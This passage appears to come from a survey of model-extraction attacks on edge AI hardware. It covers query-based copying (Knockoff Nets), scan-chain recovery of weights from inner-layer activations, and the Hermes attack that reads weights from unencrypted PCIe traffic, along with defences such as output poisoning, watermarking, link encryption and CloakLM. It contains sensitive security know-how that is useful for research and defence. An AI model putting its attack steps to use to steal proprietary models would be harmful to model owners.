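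An attacker who chooses the inputs can fill those gaps and concentrate on doubtful cases. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes doing this in rounds. The attacker trains a copy, makes a slightly altered version of each picture by changing its pixels in the direction that most increases the copy's loss, and asks the victim to label the new versions. The set doubles each round, so 1,000 pictures become 64,000 after six rounds. The victim's labels for the altered pictures show the attacker how it answers where the copy's predictions change.

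Filming a screen with the device's camera would blur such small changes, so this method works best if the attacker can supply exact pixel values. A sensible attacker would probably combine the two approaches, first recording ordinary use and then choosing inputs to cover whatever the recording lacked.

### Defences built for online services

Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, altered outputs and restricted access among an online provider's tools. PRADA, one of the first monitoring systems, looks for unnatural patterns in a customer's queries. According to Nayan and colleagues, PRADA often detected every attack in tests, but a later attack evaded it by using ordinary public pictures.

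A maker could build such a monitor into a device and shut the device down when queries look suspicious. But the monitor would find nothing suspicious if the attacker only recorded normal use. A simple limit on the number of queries would also stop the owner's camera, which is the same problem as with the decaying memristors. Monitoring is therefore of little use on an owned device, except perhaps against crude attacks that use unrelated pictures.

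Rounding the scores barely works even online, since two decimal places were enough for 99% of the copy's accuracy. Deliberately misleading scores are more effective. Nayan and colleagues examined two such defences and tested both against Knockoff Nets:

- Prediction Poison changes the scores so that they push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Its designers reported that it lowered a copy's accuracy by up to 65%.
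- Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong answers when an input looks unlike the victim's normal task. In its designers' tests, it brought one copy's accuracy down to 14.3%.

In the tests by Nayan and colleagues, Prediction Poison hurt the copies more, while Adaptive Misinformation needed less computation. Neither lowered the victim's accuracy by more than about 1%, but both used a lot of energy. On LeNet, a very small network, energy use rose from under one joule to about 30. The measurements came from an Intel processor, so the figures would differ on a drone, but a battery-powered device has little energy to spare.

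Both defences are weaker when the attacker has the device. If the accelerator writes the true scores to off-chip memory and a program alters them afterwards, a tap can record them before the change. The maker would have to alter the scores before they leave the chip. Even then, a defence that hardly affects the victim's accuracy must leave the top-scoring label unchanged for most ordinary inputs, so an attacker can ignore the misleading scores and train on the labels. Adaptive Misinformation is weaker still, because recordings of ordinary use contain the kind of input whose scores it leaves largely unaltered. It could also be dangerous in a car, because it could make the network mislabel an unusual object on the road.

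Defences that change the victim are more likely to remain effective. *MISLEADER* replaces the victim with an ensemble, a group of networks that answer together, trained so that copies learn poorly from their answers. Another defence, EDM, lowered the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10, and *MISLEADER* lowered it by at least another five percentage points. The protection also held as the query budget grew, which is important when nobody limits the budget. However, the device has to store and run several networks. *DivQAT* is aimed more directly at edge devices because it strengthens quantized networks, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory.

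A maker can also watermark the victim by training it to give chosen responses to certain secret inputs, in the hope that any copy will learn them too. If a suspect product gives the same responses, the maker has evidence of theft. Other methods compare the two models without a watermark. *CREDIT* (2026) proposes a way to verify ownership with a mathematical guarantee and tests it against copies trained on random queries, as in Knockoff Nets.

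This approach doesn't depend on limiting queries, so it can still work after someone else has the device. But it cannot prevent the copying, and the maker has to find the copy, test it and have a legal remedy against whoever made it. The maker could plausibly do this if a competitor sold a camera with a stolen model, but the approach wouldn't help if a captured drone's network ended up in another country's weapons.

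### Accurate copies that disagree with the victim

The original Knockoff Nets experiments measured accuracy for the four classifiers, but not fidelity, which is how often a copy gives the same answer as its victim. The bird classifier was right on 76.5% of the test pictures and its copy on 68.0%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 44.5% to 91.5% of them. For the eye-disease classifier, the possible range is 6% to 90%. The copy of the everyday-object classifier that learned from the victim's own pictures was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the victim, so it must have given a different answer on at least 3.8% of the test pictures.

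Training on the victim's scores pushes the copy towards fidelity, but only on the pictures the attacker used. Elsewhere the copy depends on what it learned in pretraining, which may lead it to the correct answer where the victim makes a mistake. *Attackers Can Do Better* gives an example with a small copy trained from scratch. The two models were both right more often when the victim was pretrained than when it was also trained from scratch, but they agreed less often overall because the copy had picked up fewer of the victim's mistakes.

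Copies with high fidelity can also give different answers. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) used Knockoff Nets to copy small networks that used census data to predict things such as whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1 and 10% of its units. Fidelity stayed above 0.91 on all three census tasks. But on the income task, the variant that differed most from the reference gave a different answer for 8 to 10% of people, even when no more than 3% of units were off.

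Baltz and colleagues also report that between 20 and 100% of people received conflicting predictions from at least one variant. This share rises with the number of variants, and they made 5,000 for each setting. On the task of predicting whether someone had moved house, it reached 100%, although each variant differed from the reference on at most a tiny share of people. The 8 to 10% figure is more useful for an attacker with one copy. Variants of a single copy may also differ less than copies trained separately.

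An attacker who holds the device can measure the copy's fidelity by running both models on new pictures, and can add every picture on which they disagree to the training set. This should bring the copy closer to the victim on the kinds of pictures the attacker tries. The two models may still respond differently to other inputs, including adversarial ones.

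## The scan-chain attack: recovering weights from the outputs of inner layers

Knockoff Nets trains a copy on the victim's final outputs, so the copy behaves much like the victim but has different weights. An attacker who can also see the values passing between layers may be able to calculate the victim's own weights, because a single layer is simple enough to solve with algebra. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) provides the best evidence, using a simulated attacker who reads those values through a chip's test port.

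The two-weight example from earlier shows why the inner values matter. With an input of 3, weights of 2 and 5 give an output of 30, and so do weights of 4 and 2.5, but the middle value is 6 in the first case and 12 in the second. Anyone who sees the 6 can divide it by 3 to get the first weight, then divide 30 by 6 to get the second.

Without the inner values, researchers have recovered exact weights only from small networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, where earlier attacks had barely got past the third layer. Its attacker could submit any input and see the raw 64-bit output. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) needed only the winning label, but its networks had just four or six hidden layers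 of 16 neurons each. Its copies matched the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that recovering a deep network from numerical outputs is not an ordinary linear regression, the standard method of fitting weights to data. The problem comes much closer to one when the attacker can see every layer's inputs and outputs.

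### One neuron, three measurements

A typical layer computes

*y* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations entering the layer, *W* is its table of weights and *b* is its list of biases, which are constants added to the sums. Each row of *W* belongs to one neuron, so neuron *j* computes

*y*ⱼ = max(0, *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ)

If neuron *j*'s output *y*ⱼ is positive, ReLU has not changed it, so *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ. The attacker has recorded *x* and *y*ⱼ, so this is a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A neuron with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 independent equations determine all of them. Every neuron in the layer receives the same *x*, so each recording gives one equation for every active neuron.

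Take a neuron with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that computes 2*a* − *b* + 3 and then applies ReLU. The attacker doesn't know the three numbers but sees these pairs:

- Inputs (0, 0) give 3, so the bias is 3.
- Inputs (1, 0) give 5, which is 2 more, so the first weight is 2.
- Inputs (0, 1) give 2, which is 1 less than the bias, so the second weight is −1.

Inputs (0, 5) would have been much less useful. The sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the attacker learns only that five times the second weight plus the bias is zero or less. With a bias of 3, the second weight could be −0.6 or any lower number.

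Positive outputs can also be uninformative. Inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give outputs 3, 5 and 7, but the third output only confirms what the first two showed, and the second weight has no effect because the second input is always 0. The attacker therefore needs inputs that vary in enough different ways, but can record them without choosing them.

Recorded activations also keep errors in one layer from affecting the recovery of the next. In the power attack that Qaiss and colleagues simulated, the attacker had to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, so an error in the first layer could cause errors in every later layer. An attacker who has recorded the inputs can solve the layers in any order.

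### Thousands of equations from one picture

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which suit this attack well. A convolutional filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of a feature map. A 3 × 3 filter applied to 64 maps has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and one bias, so the attacker must solve for 577 unknowns. If the filter's output map measures 56 × 56, it contains 3,136 values, all computed with the same weights and bias. One picture therefore gives the attacker up to 3,136 equations, more than five times as many as needed.

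ResNet-50, the example network from earlier, has a layer of this shape. Its later layers have more unknowns and smaller maps, so they need more pictures:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Unknowns per filter or neuron | Equations per picture, at most | Fewest pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 3 × 3 filter reading 64 maps | 577 | 3,136 | 1 |
| Late 3 × 3 filter reading 512 maps | 4,609 | 49 | 95 |
| Final layer, with 2,048 inputs | 2,049 | 1 | 2,049 |

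A camera taking thirty pictures a second would produce 2,049 pictures in just over a minute. The Knockoff Nets copies took 60,000 pictures and still didn't have the victim's weights. But 2,049 is a minimum, and several things raise the number actually needed.

### What spoils the count

The most obvious problem is that an output ReLU has set to zero gives the attacker no equation. If the early filter's output is positive at half its positions, 1,568 equations remain, which is still plenty. If it is positive at only a tenth, about 314 remain and the attacker needs at least one more picture. A filter that outputs zero everywhere provides no equations, but it also has no effect on the model's results for those pictures. A copy without it would behave the same until some unusual input activated the filter in the original model.

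Equations from neighbouring pixels often add little new information. Two adjacent 3 × 3 windows share six of their nine positions, and a patch of clear sky can produce nearly the same equation hundreds of times. If one of the 64 input maps is zero throughout, the nine weights applied to it stay unknown however many positions the attacker records. More varied pictures help, but extra frames of the same scene usually do not.

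Many networks also use pooling, which shrinks a map, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. If the chip does this before writing to memory, 3,136 values become 784. That is still more than 577, but the attacker no longer knows which of four windows produced each value. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes a way to work out the pooling from the number of outputs written to DRAM, so a tap on such a chip might never capture the unpooled map. An attacker could guess the windows, solve for the weights, use them to correct the guesses and repeat, but this process might settle on a wrong answer.

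An 8-bit network rounds every activation to one of 256 levels, which introduces errors into the recovered weights. Suppose the levels for the two-input neuron are 0.7 apart. Its outputs of 3, 5 and 2 become 2.8, 4.9 and 2.1, and the attacker calculates 2.1*a* − 0.7*b* + 2.8. Larger inputs reduce the error. For example, inputs (10, 0) give 23, which rounds to 23.1, so the attacker estimates the first weight as 2.03. Extra equations also help, because the rounding errors partly cancel out. But the inputs can't be too large, because the chip cuts off anything above its highest level. If the weights also have only 256 possible values, the attacker may be able to round each estimate to the nearest one and recover the weight exactly.

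Finally, a bus tap records bytes without labels. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) notes that an attacker who doesn't know the network's architecture would struggle to tell which data belong to which layer. The attacker would first have to infer the layers' shapes from the traffic, then work out the order in which the chip stores each map. They can try arrangements until one fits, because a wrong one is very unlikely to satisfy 3,136 equations with only 577 unknowns.

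### Reading a chip through its test port

A scan chain is a circuit that manufacturers use to check chips for faults. It links the chip's registers, which hold the values in use at a given moment, so that a tester can stop the chip and shift their contents out. Researchers had used scan chains to attack encryption chips for years before Potluri and Aysu applied the idea to neural networks.

The assumed attacker works for an outside company that tests chips for the maker. The chip's test port may also stay active after sale so that technicians can test devices in the field, in which case someone holding the device might be able to use it too. The attacker knows the number and type of layers, has found the relevant register by reverse-engineering the chip, and can submit any input, but cannot read the weights directly.

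Potluri and Aysu based the victim on Eyeriss, a published design for an edge accelerator. One of its registers holds the output of a neuron after ReLU, just before the chip sends it to DRAM. The attacker runs the network until the register holds the desired output, reads it, and repeats this for other neurons and inputs.

In the first layer, the attacker can set every input to zero except one and raise that one until the neuron becomes active. From there, a small change δ in the input changes the output in proportion to the weight:

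*w* = (*f*(*c* + δ) − *f*(*c*)) / δ

where *f*(*c*) is the neuron's output when the input is *c*. The bias is then *f*(*c*) − *cw*. In one network trained on handwritten digits, a neuron gave zero until the input reached 0.61. Measuring around an input of 1.4, where the neuron was safely active, gave a weight of 0.0385 and a bias of −0.0236, both correct.

Changing one pixel doesn't directly reveal a second-layer weight, because it changes the output of every active neuron in the first layer, and the attacker would see only the combined effect. Potluri and Aysu therefore look for an input that activates just one first-layer neuron. If a pixel changes by δ and reaches that neuron through a known weight *w*₁, the second-layer output changes by δ × *w*₁ × *w*₂, where *w*₂ is the unknown second-layer weight. Dividing by δ × *w*₁ gives *w*₂. The attacker repeats this procedure for the deeper layers.

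Finding such inputs is the hard part. A week-long random search on a computing cluster tried more than ten billion candidates without success, so the researchers wrote the conditions as linear inequalities and used a standard solver. A weight is also hard to measure when it and the bias are both negative. The neuron always outputs zero if only that weight's input is active, because the previous layer's ReLU never outputs a negative number. The attacker therefore activates a second input with a known positive weight to keep the output above zero while measuring the negative weight.

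The scan-chain attack was tested on six small fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. For the four largest, the table compares it with a 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, which has access only to the network's final output. The error is the largest in any recovered weight or bias.

| Neurons in each layer | Parameters | Queries, scan chain | Queries, final output | Largest error, scan chain | Largest error, final output |
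|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 43,000 | 2,970,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 15,300 | 602,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 8,200 | 371,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 2,200 | 228,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The scan-chain attack needed about 90 times fewer queries on average. At thirty inferences a second, 2,970,000 queries would take more than a day and 43,000 would take about 24 minutes, not counting the time spent reading out registers.

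Potluri and Aysu also describe their attack as 2²⁰·⁷ (about 1.7 million) times more accurate on average. That average comes almost entirely from the 784–32–1 network, where the error shrank about nine-million-fold, compared with 23-fold on 80–40–20–1. The extra precision hardly matters for copying. If weights between −1 and 1 have 256 possible values, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and even the larger errors in the table are far smaller than that. The paper doesn't report how often the copies classify pictures correctly, but with errors this small they should give the same answers as the victims on practically every input.

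The more important limits come from the experimental setup. The researchers ran the attack only on a software simulation of the accelerator. Their networks used 64-bit numbers, while edge devices often use 8-bit ones, and they left 8-bit networks for later work. They did not test convolutional networks, although they argue that reading the output of a pooling layer would be enough to attack them.

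### Random inputs and least squares

In *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Jiang, Potluri and Ho used random inputs instead of searching for special ones. Their attacker records the output of every layer. This provides each layer's inputs and outputs, so the attacker can solve for that layer's weights with the equations described above. They used least squares, which finds the weights that fit the recorded pairs with the smallest total squared error.

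Their networks used the sigmoid function instead of ReLU:

*h*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

The sigmoid function squeezes every sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker can reverse it. For example, an output of 0.88 means that the sum was about 2. Every output therefore gives a full equation. Jiang and colleagues leave ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero, for future research. The obvious adaptation would be to keep only the positive outputs, though that would require more recordings.

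The simulated attack targeted 14 networks that read handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, so a first-layer neuron has 785 unknowns (784 weights and a bias). For most of the networks, 785 queries were enough because each query could be used to recover every layer. Twelve of the copies matched the victim's accuracy, and the largest loss was about one percentage point, from 97.06% to 96.1%. With only 550 queries, too few to determine the first layer fully, most copies reached about 90% accuracy.

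The 2021 attack did worse in this comparison. Its solver failed on a whole layer in five of the 14 networks, all with at least two hidden layers, and the resulting copies were about 10% accurate, no better than guessing. The attack relies on switching neurons off, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair if those networks also used sigmoid, which never gives exactly zero. The 2021 attack also needed 51,530 queries for a 784–32–10 network, more than three times the figure Potluri and Aysu gave for 784–32–1. The extra outputs add too few weights to explain the gap, so the two papers probably count queries differently.

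Jiang and colleagues also measured how many of the equations were independent. In one network, each third-layer neuron had 65 unknowns, but even 785 completely random inputs gave only 46 independent equations. The second layer's outputs were mostly very close to 0 or 1, so they varied too little, which is the same difficulty as with the patch of sky.

When many sets of weights fit the data, the method picks the one with the smallest weights. That can preserve accuracy on ordinary digits, but according to the paper it doesn't guarantee fidelity. The 19 missing equations would matter most to an attacker preparing adversarial inputs, because the copy could be wrong on the unusual inputs that such an attack relies on.

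Jiang and colleagues also tried the attack against defences that distort the input to remove adversarial changes. Smoothing the picture made almost no difference. Rounding the pixels very coarsely hindered the attack more, because it turned the small random inputs that worked best for the attack into zeros. The attacker could use larger inputs, but the results were less accurate.

### From a test port to a memory bus

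With access to a scan chain through the test port, an attacker can stop the chip at a chosen moment and read a value that may never leave it. They get the value at full precision and know which neuron produced it. A tap on the memory bus can't stop the chip or choose a register. It records whatever the chip writes to DRAM, which may already be rounded, pooled, compressed or encrypted.

In Eyeriss, the number that Potluri and Aysu read from the register is about to go to DRAM. If the chip writes it out unencrypted and unpooled, a tap on the memory bus can record the same number a moment later, and it can record the whole feature map without stopping the chip.

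The equations apply unchanged to memory traffic, since they need only a layer's inputs and outputs. The least-squares method also applies, and it can use recordings of normal operation because it needs no particular inputs. Changing one input slightly works in the first layer if the attacker can supply exact pixel values, but 8-bit rounding may hide a very small change. Activating one neuron at a time is unnecessary because the attacker can already see each layer's inputs.

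All this assumes that every layer's output reaches DRAM. A chip with enough internal memory may run two or three layers before writing anything out. The STM32N6, for example, could keep many of ResNet-50's activations in internal memory. The attacker would then see the input and output of each group of layers but not the values in between, which is the earlier problem of hidden middle values on a much smaller scale. They could train a copy of each group on its input-output pairs, join the copies, and train the result further on the victim's final scores. This replication attack on parts of a network should be easier than copying the whole network at once, because each part has fewer weights and the attacker can see its complete output.

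The two attacks also require different defences, so a maker needs both. Potluri and Aysu suggest borrowing protections from encryption chips, such as clearing the registers whenever the chip enters test mode, but this would not stop a bus tap. Encrypting the DRAM would stop the tap from reading activations but would leave the registers readable through an open test port.

### A warning and its source

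Isakov and colleagues warn that exposed activations can reveal the weights, but the only paper they cite for this, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, studies input gradients instead of activations. An input gradient lists how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Some services provide input gradients to explain a model's decision, often as a picture highlighting the pixels that mattered most.

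Gradients can reveal weights. While the two-input neuron is active, its output rises by 2 for each unit of *a* and falls by 1 for each unit of *b*, so its gradient is (2, −1), the neuron's two weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then jumps by an amount that reveals that neuron's weights. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, an attacker can recover such a network by searching for these jumps. In their experiments, reaching 95% accuracy at reading digits took ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For larger networks such as ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

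A device that only runs a trained network doesn't calculate gradients, so none would cross its memory bus. An attacker could estimate one by changing each input value in turn, but a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take about 84 minutes at thirty inferences a second. The warning from Isakov and colleagues is still right, because it follows from the algebra of a single layer. The later scan-chain papers are much better evidence for it than the source they cite.

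### Has anyone done this on a real device?

No published experiment seems to have recorded activations on a real device's memory bus and used them to train a copy or calculate the weights. One may exist in research on models split between protected and unprotected hardware, where activations must pass between the two. The known attacks on memory traffic work differently. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* describes several that use the pattern of reads and writes to work out a network's structure, and one that reads the weights directly from a bus. By its count, 81% of the attacks and defences in this field concern the structure and 19% the weights.

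*DeepFreeze* (2021) is one of two experiments that come close to the scan-chain attack. It recovered a model from the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial edge device, with a cold boot attack, which reads what remains in memory after the power goes off. Some of the recovered weights were wrong, and the researchers corrected them with further training that didn't require the original training data. *DeepFreeze* therefore started from damaged weights, whereas the scan-chain attack starts from activations.

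Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, did recover activations by measuring the electromagnetic emission of an edge device running a language model. They used the activations to predict the words the model was producing. The predictions were 94.3% accurate on the words the attack had prepared for. They also reconstructed the meaning of users' prompts. They wanted to read private text, so they didn't try to copy the model, and values estimated from electromagnetic emission are probably too noisy for the precise equations above.

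One likely reason for the gap is that the attack is useful only when the weights are hidden but the activations are not. This can happen when the maker encrypts only the weights to save time and power. A few thousand varied pictures could then be enough to work out much of the model, even though the maker may think it is safe.

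## The Hermes attack: reading the whole model from unencrypted traffic

If the weights cross the board unencrypted, an attacker can record them without solving equations or training a copy. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) copied three image classifiers this way from ordinary graphics cards in *Hermes Attack*. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals, and the attack needed only one picture for each model.

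Zhu and colleagues put the tap on the link between the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), which does the network's arithmetic. In a desktop computer, the GPU sits on a separate card with its own memory, and the two processors exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in hardware. The attacker is a paying customer. Black Hat Europe's *Hermes Attack* (2020), the announcement of a talk on the research, gives the example of a face-authentication model that one company licenses to another for perhaps a million dollars a year. The customer has physical access to the machine and could avoid the fee by copying the model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the maker has protected both processors well, for instance by encrypting the disk, but has left the link between them unencrypted.

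### From a million packets to a network

Besides the picture and the answer, the link carries the weights, the commands that control the GPU, and small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one kind of calculation, such as a convolution. The activations mostly stay in the GPU's own memory.

A recording of this traffic is hard to interpret. NVIDIA does not publish the format of the commands, and the traffic does not include each layer's type, because the main processor determines that before it sends anything. Most of the traffic is also irrelevant. When one of the cards ran a small digit-reading network once, only about 20,000 of the 1,077,756 data packets were useful. The packets arrive out of order, and unrelated ones can appear in the middle of a block of weights.

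Zhu and colleagues solved the first two problems before the attack, using their own models. They had the GPU perform known operations and found these in the recorded traffic, which revealed the command formats. They then ran networks whose layers they knew and recorded which kernels each type of layer used, building a database for identifying the layers of models they had never seen. The database applies to other models because most developers use NVIDIA's standard library, so a convolutional layer in an unfamiliar network usually runs the same kernel as one in a known network.

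During the attack, the victim processes one picture while the tap records. PCIe replies can arrive out of order, but each has a tag that matches it to a request, and the requests are in the right order. The attacker's software uses these tags to sort the packets, discards the irrelevant ones, and looks up the kernels in the database.

The attacker then works out how the layers connect. The command that starts a kernel includes the memory addresses of its input and output. If one kernel writes its output to address 200 and another reads its input from there, the first kernel's layer feeds the second's. Following all the addresses produces a diagram of the whole network, including the shortcuts in a ResNet, where a layer's output skips past the next few layers.

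The same commands contain the address of each layer's weights, and earlier traffic shows what the processor sent there. The GPU often copies weights to a second address before using them, and it reuses old addresses for new data, so the software has to keep track of what each address held at each moment. The traffic doesn't give the size of the largest blocks of weights, but the software can calculate it from the layer's shape. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is

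*N* = *w* × *h* × *c*ᵢₙ × *c*ₒᵤₜ

where *w* and *h* are the width and height of the filters, *c*ᵢₙ is the number of feature maps the layer reads and *c*ₒᵤₜ is the number it writes. A layer with 3 × 3 filters that reads 64 maps and writes 64 therefore has 36,864 weights, or 147,456 bytes at four bytes each.

### Equal accuracy on three graphics cards

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three NVIDIA cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They tested the copied VGG16 and ResNet-20 models on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the copied digit reader on 10,000 MNIST digits.

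| Victim | Weights and biases | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, all three cards | Minutes to rebuild (GT 730, 1080 Ti, 2080 Ti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit reader | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5, 8, 11 |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 17, 11, 12 |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6, 9, 10 |

The time depended mainly on the number of packets and much less on the model's size. VGG16 has 55 times as many parameters as ResNet-20 but took at most three times as long. These times exclude the preparation, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a massive reverse-engineering effort without saying how long it took. An attacker has to do that work only once for each combination of GPU and software, and can then reuse it on any model that runs on that combination.

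A copy with the victim's weights and layers should agree with the victim on practically every input, including adversarial ones, though Zhu and colleagues did not measure fidelity. The rebuilt networks lacked only the dropout layers, which switch off random units during training and have no effect afterwards.

PCIe helps the attacker because it detects transmission errors and resends the data. Errors can make the copied model much less accurate. In the usual 32-bit format, one wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The cold boot attack in *DeepFreeze* read a model from a Raspberry Pi's memory with 0.04% of the weights wrong, and the copy lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. With the higher error rates of earlier cold boot attacks, the loss reached 70% before any correction.

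The attacked models were small and publicly available, but the attack did not use prior knowledge of their layers. A larger version of VGG16, with about 500 MB of weights, produced slightly more traffic than would fit in the recorder's 4 GB of memory for that direction. Zhu and colleagues expected a recorder with 64 GB to solve this. It is less certain that the database would work with software that merges several layers into one kernel, since they relied on each type of layer having its own kernel.

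### Which edge devices have such a link

Zhu and colleagues name surveillance devices and self-driving cars among the likely targets, but they tested the attack only on desktop graphics cards. Many edge devices have no PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* explains that the processor and built-in GPU share the same DRAM in Tegra chips, which are used in Jetson computers such as those in the Zaporizhzhia drones. The STM32N6 also has its processor and accelerator on one chip. An attacker would have to tap the memory bus of such a device instead. Unencrypted weights would be readable there too, but the attacker would have to separate them from the other data in memory.

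Some larger systems are more like the desktop machines in the experiment. NVIDIA's DRIVE platform for cars supports a separate GPU, connected over PCIe or a faster link called NVLink. The IGX Orin and Clara AGX developer kits can also have a separate GPU beside the built-in one, according to another NVIDIA guide.

Small plug-in accelerators also have an external link, and the amount of data that crosses it depends on how much memory they have. According to Coral's guide *Edge TPU Compiler*, the Edge TPU, which connects by PCIe or USB, has about 8 MB of memory for weights. A model that fits crosses the link once, at the first inference, and stays on the chip until another model replaces it. The 25 MB network from earlier would not fit, so at least 17 MB would have to come from external memory for every picture.

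The Hailo-8, another accelerator, works similarly. Hailo's compiler splits a network that is too large for the chip into parts beforehand, and software on the main processor loads them over PCIe as the network runs, according to a thread on Hailo's forum, *Hailo-8 for attention-based object detection models*. The newer Hailo-10H has several gigabytes of its own memory and runs models entirely from there, according to another thread, *Does it have PCIe ATS/PRI/PASID capabilities?* An attacker would have to repeat the preparation for each of these accelerators because their commands and programs differ from NVIDIA's.

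Loading the weights once and keeping them gives the attacker less time to record them, but it is weak protection on a device the attacker owns, because they can switch it off, start the tap and switch it on again. An attacker who can't restart the device, or who connects the tap too late, would see only pictures, commands and answers, but could still use the pictures and answers for a replication attack. On a device that reloads its weights for every picture, the attacker can start recording at any time.

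### Reading a model compared with training one

The table compares the Hermes attack with Knockoff Nets, which trains a copy on the victim model's outputs. The two attacks were tested on different victim models, so their accuracy figures are only roughly comparable.

| | Hermes | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker records | Unencrypted traffic while the model loads and runs | Inputs and final scores |
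| Pictures needed | 1 | 60,000 in the main experiments |
| What the attacker must know | Command formats, and the kernels each type of layer uses | Almost nothing about the victim |
| What the attacker must have | A tap and a database for that hardware and software | A pool of pictures and a pretrained network |
| Copy's accuracy, relative to the victim | 100% | 81–96% |
| Weights | The victim's own | Different |

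*DeepFreeze* calls a copy with the same layers and weights as the victim model an exact extraction. This is stricter than the functional equivalence defined by Jagielski and colleagues, which requires only that the copy always give the same answers as the victim.

Most of the work in exact copying is figuring out how the hardware and software communicate, which the attacker must do before stealing the first model. Training a substitute avoids this work, but the attacker has to collect new input-output pairs and train a new network for every victim. Training is therefore probably easier for someone who wants to copy one camera's model, while a customer who licenses many models on the same type of machine would get more from tapping the traffic.

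An exact copy also contains any watermark the maker put into the original model. If the thief sold the copy unchanged, the maker could show that the weights were identical, which is much stronger evidence of copying than similar outputs from the two models. The thief could disguise the copy by training it further, but this would take some effort and might make it less faithful to the original.

Recovering exact weights is much harder with power analysis, partly because of rounding. Qaiss and colleagues explain that in the common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 gives 8 after rounding, so an attacker watching that sum can't tell which was added.

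### Encrypting the link

Zhu and colleagues considered encryption the obvious defence. They noted in 2020 that it would be easy to add on the main processor's side, but that ordinary GPUs could not decrypt the traffic. NVIDIA has since added decryption to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, as part of a feature called confidential computing. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the feature encrypts commands, kernels and data on the PCIe link, which covers everything the Hermes attack reads.

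Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) agree in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this makes attacks like Hermes harder, but they found that an H100 GPU still leaked some information. Some of the bookkeeping data sent with its commands was unencrypted, and larger transfers took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. Neither leak reveals the weights. The model's structure is harder to hide. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes an attack that recovers it from memory addresses alone, even when the data are encrypted.

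The encryption can add little delay. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for language models on well-configured servers and 30–40% on badly configured ones. They work for Confidential.ai, but each comparison used the same machine with the protection on and off. Much of the avoidable slowdown came from sending commands one at a time, since each took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a synthetic test, a step with about 180 separate commands took 2.41 times as long with encryption as without it, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the commands.

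These figures come from expensive servers and may not apply to a camera. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at about 10 GB per second, so sending 25 MB of weights would take about 2.5 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a device that loads its model once. An accelerator that reloaded the weights for each of 30 pictures a second would spend 75 milliseconds of every second on transfers, even at server speed. It would also need its own cipher hardware. Encrypting this link doesn't protect data in a separate DRAM chip, which needs its own encryption.

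### CloakLM: scrambling the layout

Many GPUs still run without encryption. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a software defence for them that leaves the weights readable but makes it harder to tell which weights belong where. The defence is designed for language models on rented servers, where the model's owner trusts the server's software but not the surrounding hardware.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and at shuffled addresses, so neighbouring blocks of weights no longer belong to neighbouring layers. It also scatters each layer across the GPU's physical memory, and can repeat this while the model is in use. It fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data out of the GPU over the link.

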